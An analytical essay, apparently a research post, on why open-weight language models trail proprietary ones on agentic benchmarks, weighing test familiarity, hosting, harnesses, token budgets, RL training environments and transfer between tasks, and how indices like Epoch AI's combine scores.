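The pattern depends on which proprietary model is used for comparison. CAISI later tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Verified and 60.7% on PortBench. DeepSeek trails that model by 0.88 logits on the public agentic test and 0.68 on the held-out one, but by only 0.06 on GPQA Diamond. GLM-5.2 trails it by similar amounts on the agentic tests, 0.80 and 0.77, and is slightly ahead on GPQA. These comparisons suggest that the gap comes from acting, and that unfamiliar tests do not widen it.

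Comparing DeepSeek with Claude Mythos Preview gives a third result. The gap grows from 0.33 on GPQA to 1.13 on SWE-bench Verified and 1.64 on PortBench. Proprietary models also differ in their strengths. GPT-5.5 did about as well on PortBench (78%) as on SWE-bench Verified (81%), whereas Opus 4.8 did much better on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench. A gap depends on both models, so it can't be attributed to a weakness in the open-weight model alone.

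The gap also depends on which public agentic test is used. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, but DeepSeek's gap to Opus 4.6 on it is 0.59 logits, almost as large as on PortBench, and its gap to GPT-5.5 is 1.65. These figures are less certain because CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the tasks. Open-weight models may be weak at cyber tasks. Developers may also pay more attention to SWE-bench Verified than to an obscure set of hacking challenges, which could leave the challenges unfamiliar to models even though they are public.

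Some of the differences may also be due to chance. CAISI reports a standard error of 5.4 points for DeepSeek's PortBench score. If the errors for Opus 4.6 are similar to those for Opus 4.8, the 0.37 increase from SWE-bench Verified to PortBench has a standard error of about 0.3, although testing both models on the same tasks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The 1.10 increase against GPT-5.5 is too large to be due to chance.

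PortBench also gives partial credit. CAISI reports the percentage of hidden test cases that the rewritten program passes, so 44% could mean that DeepSeek rewrote 44% of the programs perfectly or that every program passed 44% of its tests. Converting such a score to logits does not give the odds of completing a task.

Even with all-or-nothing scoring, the same difference in capability can produce different gaps, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose two models are 1.15 logits apart, about as far as DeepSeek and Opus 4.6 on CAISI's scale. If all the tasks on a test are equally hard and the stronger model solves 50%, the weaker one solves 24%, and the gap is the full 1.15 logits. If instead a third of the tasks are 4 logits easier and a third are 4 logits harder, the stronger model still solves 50%, but the weaker one solves 40%, and the gap shrinks to 0.42 logits. DeepSeek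 may therefore be closer to Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified partly because many of its tasks are too easy or too hard to separate the two models.

CAISI has results for individual tasks, so it could avoid this problem by estimating capability separately for each kind of test. Comparing tests on the same subject would also help. SWE-bench Verified and PortBench both test programming, but GPQA Diamond asks about science and ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles, so the difference between the gaps on those last two tests could reflect their subjects rather than how familiar the tests are.

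### Models that trail on public agentic tests

Five months earlier, CAISI (2025) had evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The agentic benchmarks in that evaluation were all public, so withheld tasks can't explain this gap. The table gives scores in percent and includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Kind of test | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss | GPT-5 | Opus 4 |
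|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Agentic, cyber | 50.5 | 42.2 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench | Agentic, cyber | 40.0 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Agentic, software | 56.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions | 89.3 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | Questions | 83.2 | 77.7 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | Questions | 83.8 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 93.1 | 82.3 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
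| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 84.3 | 72.9 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

The comparison with Opus 4 is some of the clearest evidence of an agentic gap. Kimi K2 Thinking was well ahead on GPQA and both mathematics tests and almost level on the other two non-agentic tests, but it trailed on all three agentic tests, by 0.28 to 0.67 logits. A difference in general capability alone would not put the same model ahead on one kind of test and behind on the other.

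Opus 4 was one of the five highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's second component, which is high for models that do better on some agentic tests than their general capability suggests. This could reflect what Anthropic had trained its models to do. Kimi K2 Thinking did not consistently trail GPT-5 by more on agentic tests. It trailed by 0.28 logits on SWE-bench Verified, about the same as on GPQA (0.25) and less than on OTIS-AIME (0.75). Its largest gap was 1.43 logits, on Cybench.

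Not all open-weight models share the weakness on Cybench, since gpt-oss beat Opus 4 there despite scoring nearly eight points lower on GPQA. But Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss on the other two agentic tests, so neither of these two open-weight models is consistently better at acting.

Kimi K3 fell behind on a public agentic test as well. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

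But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so it can sustain a long series of actions at least sometimes. Its lower average may be due more to unreliability or gaps in particular cyber skills than to an inability to act over many steps.

Open-weight models also do not always trail on private agentic tests. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack 100 private websites and software interfaces without seeing their source code. In November, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 tasks, one fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 12, the same number as GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of three or four points, so DeepSeek and Claude were effectively tied.

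BB Arena has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells similar exercises for training AI models. Safeguards may also have held some proprietary models back, since BB Arena tracks refusals as well as solved tasks. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every open-weight model falls behind whenever a test is both private and agentic.

### Seventeen public and private benchmarks

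In a broader analysis from 2026, open-weight models were about eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks and four to six months behind on nine public ones.

The researchers set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points. For each threshold, they counted the months between the first proprietary model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 crossed in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. If the same two models were the first to cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the researchers counted the pair only once.

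This produced about 110 gaps. The researchers dated each gap to the open-weight model's release and fitted one smooth trend for public benchmarks and another for private ones. Both trends were lowest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and have risen since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so their agreement suggests the rise is real.

Some benchmarks lacked results for important models. The researchers discarded a gap if a missing model would probably have crossed the threshold first and changed the gap significantly. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgments, but the researchers kept some gaps that it had rejected.

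The method tends to give longer lags than looking for the closest earlier match. Suppose three successive proprietary models reach 20%, 25% and 30% in months 0, 3 and 6, and the first open-weight model to pass 20% scores 30% in month 10. That model closes gaps of ten, seven and four months, which average seven, although a proprietary model first reached 30% only four months earlier. This could inflate the private lag in particular if testers try fewer open-weight models on private benchmarks, because each model tested would cross more thresholds at once. Discarding gaps where a model is missing reduces the problem but requires judgment.

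The analysis can't isolate agentic tasks. The researchers also sorted the benchmarks by category and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private. They concluded they had too little data to say much about the categories.

Even so, acting can't explain why the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, because only one benchmark in each group is clearly agentic. These are METR's time horizons, among the eight private benchmarks, and Terminal-Bench, among the nine public ones. The other private benchmarks are two sets of research mathematics problems, two sets of abstract puzzles, and tests of common-sense questions, long stories and unusual machine-learning code.

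Familiarity may not explain all of the difference. The public set includes old tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, on which the leading models score too high to differ much, while the private set includes much harder problems. Many of the public scores also come from developers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems, and testing through proprietary services has exposed some ARC-AGI puzzles, so some private tests are not equally private for all developers. If proprietary models benefited from this, the lag measured on private tests is longer than the true lag.

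A fairer comparison would divide a single benchmark into public and private halves, as *GIM* (2026) does with tasks that combine several cognitive domains. It estimated the ability of 47 model configurations on each half, and the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.97. No model did visibly better on the public half.

*GIM* is a new benchmark, so developers have had little time to train on its public tasks, and older benchmarks may be more contaminated. Its result still shows that keeping tasks private doesn't by itself change how models rank. To test the effect on agents, researchers could split an agentic benchmark into public and private tasks in the same way, then compare open-weight and proprietary models on both sets as the public tasks age.

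### Self-reported scores

Developers' own results usually make the gap look smaller, mainly because developers choose which tests to publish. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that none of the 35 benchmarks tested cyber skills or long documents, and none was a serious test of mathematics.

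However, by scaling01's count, 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot included were agentic and another eight tested coding. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, so it must have won at least seven of the agentic ones. This suggests that open-weight models can compete on agentic tests that their developers choose, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot trained for those tests or selected them afterwards because Kimi K3 did well.

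### Hosting open-weight models

Anyone can run an open-weight model, and some people run it incorrectly. People with private tests often send them to outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data, and a mistake in a host's software can make the model slightly worse without any obvious sign. Such mistakes make the gap between open-weight and proprietary models look larger, especially on private tests.

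Hosting faults can also resemble a lack of agentic ability. Suppose a host corrupts 1% of a model's responses. The model would lose about one point on a test of single questions. In a task with 50 tool calls, 39% of runs would contain at least one corrupted response. If the model recovered in half of those runs, about a fifth of all runs could still fail because of the fault.

CAISI avoided outside hosts by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented servers with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, which ruled out any large fault in the setup. But a question-answering test like GPQA could easily miss a small fault that matters over a 50-step task, so reproducing an agentic score would have been a better check.

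CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to offer that version to its own users. CAISI's results matched Z.ai's on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test, so the compression probably did little harm to the model's ability to answer questions.

### Prompts, harnesses and safeguards

Small differences in set-up can change a model's score even when the hosting is sound. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without Z.ai's recommended prompt, which tells the model how to lay out its answer. A tester who doesn't know about such a prompt will underestimate the model. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models in its cyber tests, and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly.

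Testing open-weight models in a harness designed for a proprietary model widens the gap. Shi and colleagues did this when they ran six other developers' models in Claude Code. CAISI instead ran every model in the same simple harness, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls. This is fairer to open-weight models, but it can understate the gap that customers experience, because it removes any advantage that proprietary models have in their developers' own products. CAISI says that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because prompts, harnesses and token budgets differ.

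Safeguards matter most for cyber tests. UK AISI and CAISI turned off the system-level safeguards of the American models they compared with Kimi K3, which is the right choice for measuring what the models can do. But the public versions refuse more requests, so the gap is smaller for a customer who wants help with an attack than in the test results.

### Token budgets

A token limit disadvantages models that need more tokens. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 generally reasons less efficiently than American models, so an equal token budget would make it look further behind. The effect should be larger on long agentic tasks, where a model may run out of tokens before it finishes.

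CAISI counts tokens as follows:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Total input counts text again each time the model rereads it. Suppose a run produces 200,000 tokens of output from 400,000 tokens of unique input, and rereading brings the total input to 30 million. The run uses 200,000 weighted tokens for output, 92,000 for unique input and 600,000 for total input. That makes 892,000, most of them for rereading. CAISI allows one million weighted tokens for each PortBench task, so a model that took many more steps to reach the same point could run out.

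Higher token limits don't necessarily change the comparison. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same proprietary models.

Giving each model the same budget in dollars would favour open-weight models. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run in one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If even a few of those runs succeeded, and the user could tell which, DeepSeek might be the better choice despite its lower success rate per run.

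## What in their training holds open-weight models back as agents?

Fairer tests shrink the gap between open-weight and proprietary agents, but some of it remains. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argued that the gap on complex tasks was widening and gave three reasons. Most open-weight models processed long inputs inefficiently. Their developers used too little computation for post-training, the stage after initial training on large amounts of text (pretraining). As agents, the models were also worse than proprietary ones at following instructions and coping with unfamiliar settings.

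The last reason restates the gap more than it explains it. But DeepSeek responded by training its model in many more kinds of environment, which suggests the company thought a lack of variety caused the gap.

### How a model learns to act

Developers usually begin by training a new model to reproduce the actions in records of agent runs (trajectories), which also contain the results of those actions. Good records are scarce, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher*, so developers generate many of them. When Z.ai trained GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, it kept runs that contained mistakes but did not train the model to reproduce the mistaken steps. According to *GLM-5* (2026), this lets a model learn to correct errors without learning to make them.

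A model trained to imitate another agent sees only the situations that agent reached. Its own mistakes can lead to situations the examples don't cover. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from its own runs, so its training can include those situations.

One of DeepSeek's RL tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. Some rules depend on earlier choices. For example, if the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least 4.0 stars, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. The model has tools for listing each city's hotels, restaurants and attractions, and for submitting its plan. A program then checks the plan against the rules, which is easy even though finding a valid plan is hard.

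Training on such a task has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times.
2. The program gives each run a reward, such as 1 for a valid plan and 0 for an invalid one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely.

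If two of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every run counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

DeepSeek used an agent to create these tasks. The agent collected data for a setting such as travel, wrote tools for using the data, and proposed a simple task with a solution and a checking program. It then gradually made the task harder, adding tools if necessary. The solution had to get its data through the tools rather than directly from the database. DeepSeek kept the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

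For coding, DeepSeek built environments from bug reports and fixes on GitHub. It kept an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and didn't break any other test.

### Why long tasks are expensive to learn from

Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right and never recovers from an error. It completes 36% of 50-step tasks, so about 97% of groups of eight runs contain both successes and failures. On 200-step tasks it succeeds less than 2% of the time, and only 13% of groups contain a success. Each run is also four times as long, so it takes about 30 times as many steps to produce a group with the mix of outcomes that the model learns from.

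Even then, the reward gives little information about individual steps. A run of 200 actions may receive a single 0 or 1, and a 0 doesn't show which action caused the failure.

Long runs also finish at very different times, so expensive processors sit idle if training has to wait for the slowest one. Z.ai reduced this problem by letting training and the generation of new runs proceed separately. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes another approach, which Moonshot used for Kimi K3. Once a set share of the runs has finished, Moonshot pauses the rest and resumes them in the next round. It also pauses each run's sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, while the model is computing, which can take up about 98% of the sandbox's lifetime.

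### Do open-weight developers have too few environments?

Lambert argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that open-weight models lag as agents because their developers get training environments later. A few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and the labs behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same material later at a steep discount. If so, open-weight models should trail most on work that developers have only recently begun to train for, and catch up as environments become cheaper. Kimi K3's results fit this, since it almost tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on command-line tasks but was further behind Claude Fable 5 on professional office work. But Lambert's account is informed opinion about a mostly private market, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

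The developers' own reports show how quickly the scale of agentic training has grown:

| Model | Parameters | Longest input (tokens) | Agentic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 128,000 | 1,827 synthetic environments, plus about 81,000 coding, search and code-interpreter tasks |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 200,000 | Over 10,000 software-engineering environments, plus command-line and search tasks |
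| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1 million | Agentic data before post-training, then more than ten specialist models merged into one |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1 million | 51.2 million sandboxes from 1.5 million starting images, and nine RL-trained models merged into one |

These counts measure different things, since an environment may contain several tasks and Moonshot started an average of 34 sandboxes from each image, some of them to test the model rather than train it. Proprietary developers rarely publish comparable figures, so outsiders can't tell how many more environments they use, if any. By 2026, though, developers were training leading open-weight models in more than a handful of settings.

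Developers also vary the harness during training. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with different combinations of tools, instructions and memory, including set-ups that imitate Claude Code and Codex. In *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the Chinese company Kuaishou describes running tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and training its coding model across harnesses. This training should make a model depend less on its developer's own harness, which would make comparisons in other harnesses fairer.

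### More computation after pretraining

DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training V3.2 as on pretraining it, and found that the model kept improving as the RL budget grew. Its results also show a large difference between two open-weight models with similar question scores (all figures are percentages):

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 84.5 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
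| AIME 2025 | 94.5 | 93.1 | 94.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 23.9 | 25.1 | 26.3 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 74.3 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| MCP-Universe (tool use) | 35.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| MCP-Mark (tool use) | 20.4 | 38.0 | 50.9 |
| Tool-Decathlon (tool use) | 17.6 | 35.2 | 29.0 |

Kimi K2 Thinking was slightly ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 on GPQA and AIME but far behind on all three tool-use tests. DeepSeek V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, beat it on Tool-Decathlon and trailed it on MCP-Mark. So being open-weight doesn't by itself determine how a model's agentic scores compare with its question-answering scores.

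Agentic training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the table can't show how much of it came from additional computation. The two models also differ in developer, size and training data. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks, and ran MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark in its own version of the environments.

Model size may be another cause. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot argues that open-weight developers kept refining RL while their models stayed at around 1 trillion parameters, which limited what the RL could achieve. Moonshot made Kimi K3 almost three times as large but also expanded its agentic training, so its results don't isolate the effect of size. DeepSeek attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to less total training compute. A shortage of size or pretraining would hold back question answering as well as agentic work, so it would explain a general lag better than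 an additional lag specific to agents.

The same problem affects GLM-5's gains. Z.ai reports an average improvement of about 20% over GLM-4.7 on eight benchmarks, seven of them agentic. But GLM-5 is also about twice the size of GLM-4.5, an earlier model in the series, and was trained on more text and longer inputs.

Kimi K3's remaining weaknesses don't look especially agentic either. By Moonshot's own figures, it scored 42.0% on SWE-Marathon, a software benchmark, compared with 35.0% for Claude Fable 5, but trailed the leading proprietary models by wide margins on Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, two sets of research-level questions. Moonshot acknowledges in the abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) that the model still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

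### Running out of context

A model's context is the text it can take into account, and in a long agentic task it fills up with commands and their results. With ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the context's length. DeepSeek V3.2 instead uses a faster scan to select 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and applies full attention only to those. This reduces the computation needed to run long tasks and to train on them.

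V3.2 still had a context limit of 128,000 tokens, and DeepSeek found that more than 20% of the test cases on BrowseComp, the web-research benchmark, exceeded it. When DeepSeek cleared the record of earlier tool calls each time the context was 80% full, the score rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. The model was the same but had room to take more steps, so a lack of context, or a harness that managed it badly, could look like a lack of agentic ability.

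The limit matters less for newer models. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% on BrowseComp when its harness condensed the context after 300,000 tokens, and 90.4% when the context could grow to a million tokens. In April 2026, three months before Kimi K3's release, Lambert wrote that open-weight models needed their context reset more often than Claude or Codex, an impression based on using the models. BrowseComp is only one test, and a model can find facts in a long context without keeping track of a complicated plan.

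DeepSeek V4 has another change meant for long tasks. When a user sends a new message, V3.2 discards its earlier reasoning and has to work out where it was. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4 keeps all its reasoning when using tools. But harnesses such as Terminus can prevent this because they present tool results as user messages. Terminus-2 may therefore have put V4 Pro at a disadvantage on Harbor-Index, although the model completed only one more task in Claude Code than in Terminus-2.

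### Real users and other models' outputs

Proprietary developers may also learn more from their customers. Lambert notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead in business use of coding agents, and they could learn from that use where agents fail and what people want. DeepSeek's prompts for training V3.2 on search and coding came from the internet or from other models, not from real users.

That difference might matter for vague or changing requests, which are harder to generate than a trip-planning task with fixed rules. But DeepSeek's experiments didn't compare synthetic prompts with real ones, so the size of any disadvantage is unknown.

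Open-weight developers can also train on the outputs of stronger proprietary models, a form of distillation. Lambert thinks people overrate its importance for Chinese models and overlook RL environments. There is a technical reason to expect limits. The most informative kind of distillation uses the student's own runs, so it covers the student's own mistakes. DeepSeek used this method to merge its V4 specialists, with the following training objective:

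loss = Σ wᵢ × D(student, teacherᵢ)

D measures how much the student and a teacher differ in the probabilities they assign to possible next tokens, and w is each teacher's weight. DeepSeek used the full set of probabilities at every position because estimates from single tokens made training less stable. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but a customer of a proprietary service usually receives little more than the text. Training on that text is closer to imitation and has the weakness described earlier.

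Proprietary models can also help developers choose training problems. For RL on mathematics and science, Z.ai chose problems that GLM-4.7 rarely or never solved but stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could. This finds useful problems without copying the stronger models' answers. It also excludes problems those models can't solve.

### Does learning one task help with others?

If developers can train agentic ability separately, training in one environment should help in others. An early test, *AgentTuning* (2023), trained Llama 2 models on 1,866 successful runs from six agentic settings, mixed with ordinary conversations. The largest model did about as well as GPT-3.5 on unfamiliar agentic tasks, while scores on general tests stayed about the same. Models trained on the runs alone did worse on unfamiliar tasks. The models learned only by imitation, so the results don't show what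 RL would do.

In one test, DeepSeek trained an early version of V3.2 with RL on only synthetic tasks, such as trip planning. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, whose environments and tools it had not seen in training. An earlier model, trained with RL in only coding and search environments, did not improve on these benchmarks.

This is evidence that agentic training sometimes carries over to other tasks, but not always. Finding bugs and searching the web both require many steps and attention to results. If training on them developed a single agentic ability, it should also have helped with customer service and other tool use. Training may need a wider variety of environments.

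In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The environments were WebShop (shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) and BabyAI (a simple grid world). The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost in each environment, with its training environment in bold.

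| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The larger model gained an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the others. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to the training environment, though 15 of the 20 transfers in the table were positive.

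The largest gain and the largest loss outside the training environment can both be explained without assuming a general ability to act. Training in SearchQA taught the model to write better searches and pick out relevant details, which helped it shop. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and a model trained there came to rely on that list, so it often failed to choose valid actions in WebShop.

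Training in several environments worked better. A model that trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and lost only 0.2 points on WebShop. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. But the models were small and trained in at most five environments, so transfer may be stronger in large models that train in thousands.

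*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training transferred better to other environments when the training environment gave the model more information to process and required more complex planning. Realism doesn't seem to explain the transfer, since training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, improved performance in SciWorld, a simulation of science tasks, more than training in the more realistic ALFWorld did. This suggests that some agentic skill is general across environments, although better planning could also help models answer questions.

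*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a larger transfer. A 35-billion-parameter model learned to predict how a command line would respond to an agent's actions, and its score for the command line rose by 14.2 points. Without further training, its scores also rose by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for search and 5.0 for other tools. These gains average about two thirds of the command-line gain. The researchers conclude that the model learned general patterns, such as how errors spread.

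But the starting model had no training in predicting environments, and the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so some may have come from learning what the new kind of task required. Predicting the result of an action is also different from choosing a good action, so these gains don't show that agents' success rates would transfer as well.

### Do question scores stay the same?

In Xi and colleagues' study, SearchQA is the environment closest to a question-answering test. Training in the other four environments lowered each model's average SearchQA score by only 0.1 points. In contrast, training elsewhere raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 3.9 points on WebShop, 4.2 on TextCraft and 10.6 on BabyAI. Agentic training can therefore improve a model's performance on some unfamiliar agentic tasks without making it noticeably better at answering questions.

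That is some evidence that agentic ability is separate in the training sense. But average scores in ALFWorld, which is clearly agentic, didn't improve either. Xi and colleagues blame unhelpful feedback and strict rules for valid actions, and SearchQA has the same problems. SearchQA also requires a search tool, so a better test would include questions answered without tools, before and after the training.

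Agentic training can weaken a model's other skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with RL on reasoning first, then agentic tasks, then general conversation, and warns that training for one goal after another can erode earlier skills. It therefore added a final round of distillation from earlier versions of the model to restore those skills. DeepSeek mixed reasoning, agentic and other tasks into one stage of V3.2's training to avoid the same problem.

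These repairs affect how we should interpret correlations between agentic and question-answering scores across finished models. If developers deliberately restore question-answering skills after agentic training, both scores will tend to rise together even when training for one skill does little for the other.

### Shaping a model's strengths on purpose

Developers also choose which skills to strengthen. DeepSeek trained Speciale, a variant of V3.2, only on reasoning data and allowed it to reason for longer. Speciale scored 99.2% on a February 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 92.5% for V3.2, and 85.7% on GPQA, compared with 82.4%. Anthropic's focus on agentic coding may explain why Claude models stand out on Epoch AI's second component.

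A developer could also weaken a skill on purpose, for example by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data to limit misuse. Someone who saw only the model's low score on a hacking test might mistake this gap in one subject for a weakness in acting over many steps.

Such a change would show that developers can adjust a particular agentic skill, but they would have to produce similar changes across several kinds of work to show that they can adjust a general agentic ability.

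### Will the gap close?

Several of the measured causes are getting easier to fix. Context limits have grown from 128,000 tokens to a million, and DeepSeek's synthetic tasks improved performance with tools that the model had never used. Developers can also generate tasks that their own models can't reliably solve, which makes them less dependent on buying environments. On a sample of 50 synthetic tasks, DeepSeek's earlier model succeeded on the first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 62% of the time.

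Smaller teams can use similar methods. *QUEST* (2026) describes an open-weight research agent with 35 billion parameters, trained entirely on synthetic tasks. The agent approached or beat proprietary agents across eight benchmarks, and its developers published the training recipe. However, web research is a relatively easy skill to replicate because the material is public and many answers are easy to check.

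The case for a lasting gap rests on fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private than code and tasks often require specialist software. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle as leading labs move into these fields. The labs also have a commercial reason to keep expanding into new fields, since many customers would switch to a cheaper open-weight model if it were just as good. Lambert concedes that there is very little evidence about these newer fields.

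Lambert also expects Chinese labs to keep up wherever they can build an environment that resembles a benchmark. The gap would then close on public benchmarks but persist in newer kinds of work, much as it can look smaller on public tests than on private ones. A lead in newer work would be hard to maintain if agentic training carried over easily between fields. The small transfers in Xi and colleagues' study make a lasting lead more plausible, but nobody has published a comparable experiment at the scale of Kimi K3.

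## When should agentic ability be measured separately?

If agentic training carries over poorly from one field to another, as Xi and colleagues found in small models, question-answering scores could become a worse guide to how well a model performs agentic tasks. Testers who merge all their results into one number might not notice, because a combined score can hide a weakness in agentic tasks.

### Epoch AI's single scale

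The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one capability (C) and each benchmark a difficulty (D) and a slope (α). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score is:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning code, are equally difficult on this scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

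Agentic tests help to determine C, but the method has no separate term for a particular strength at agentic tasks, so it treats that strength as random variation around each expected score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on the index even if it is very capable in its own field. The index lets readers compare models from different years that took different tests, but it doesn't show whether a model's abilities are uneven.

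Epoch AI's separate scales for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity restore some of that detail. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in one field. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. Its residual in mathematics is the difference between its two scores, 5 index points.

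These residuals can be consistent across generations of a model family. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher on the software scale than overall. They score lower in mathematics than overall, although the difference is within one point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The cyber scale adds information that the general index lacks. The general collection contains almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 for the cyber scale. Open-weight models trail by six to seven months on this scale, so someone who relied on their general lag of four months would overestimate their cyber skills. However, Epoch AI adjusts every field's scale to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the scales can't show whether models are improving faster in one field than in another.

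None of the three is an agentic scale, but Epoch AI's online explorer lets readers build one from benchmarks they choose. A scale built from agentic tests in several fields would come close to a public measure of the agentic residual. It would probably understate the residual, though, because some of those tests also help determine the general score.

### What CAISI and Artificial Analysis combine

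CAISI also gives each model a single score, but it weights five fields equally, so a field doesn't count for more because it has more benchmarks. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, one set of hacking challenges counted as much as three mathematics competitions combined. Readers can't tell from the total whether a model is weak at agentic tasks or at something else, such as abstract puzzles, but they can check the scores CAISI publishes for each benchmark.

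Artificial Analysis used to offer the most direct comparison between agentic and general ability. In August 2026, it showed an Agentic Index, covering tool use, planning, autonomy and complex problem solving, on the same page as its general Intelligence Index. A later list of its indices has no general agentic index, only narrower ones for coding agents, cyber defence and several professions. Meanwhile, agentic tasks became a larger part of the Intelligence Index.

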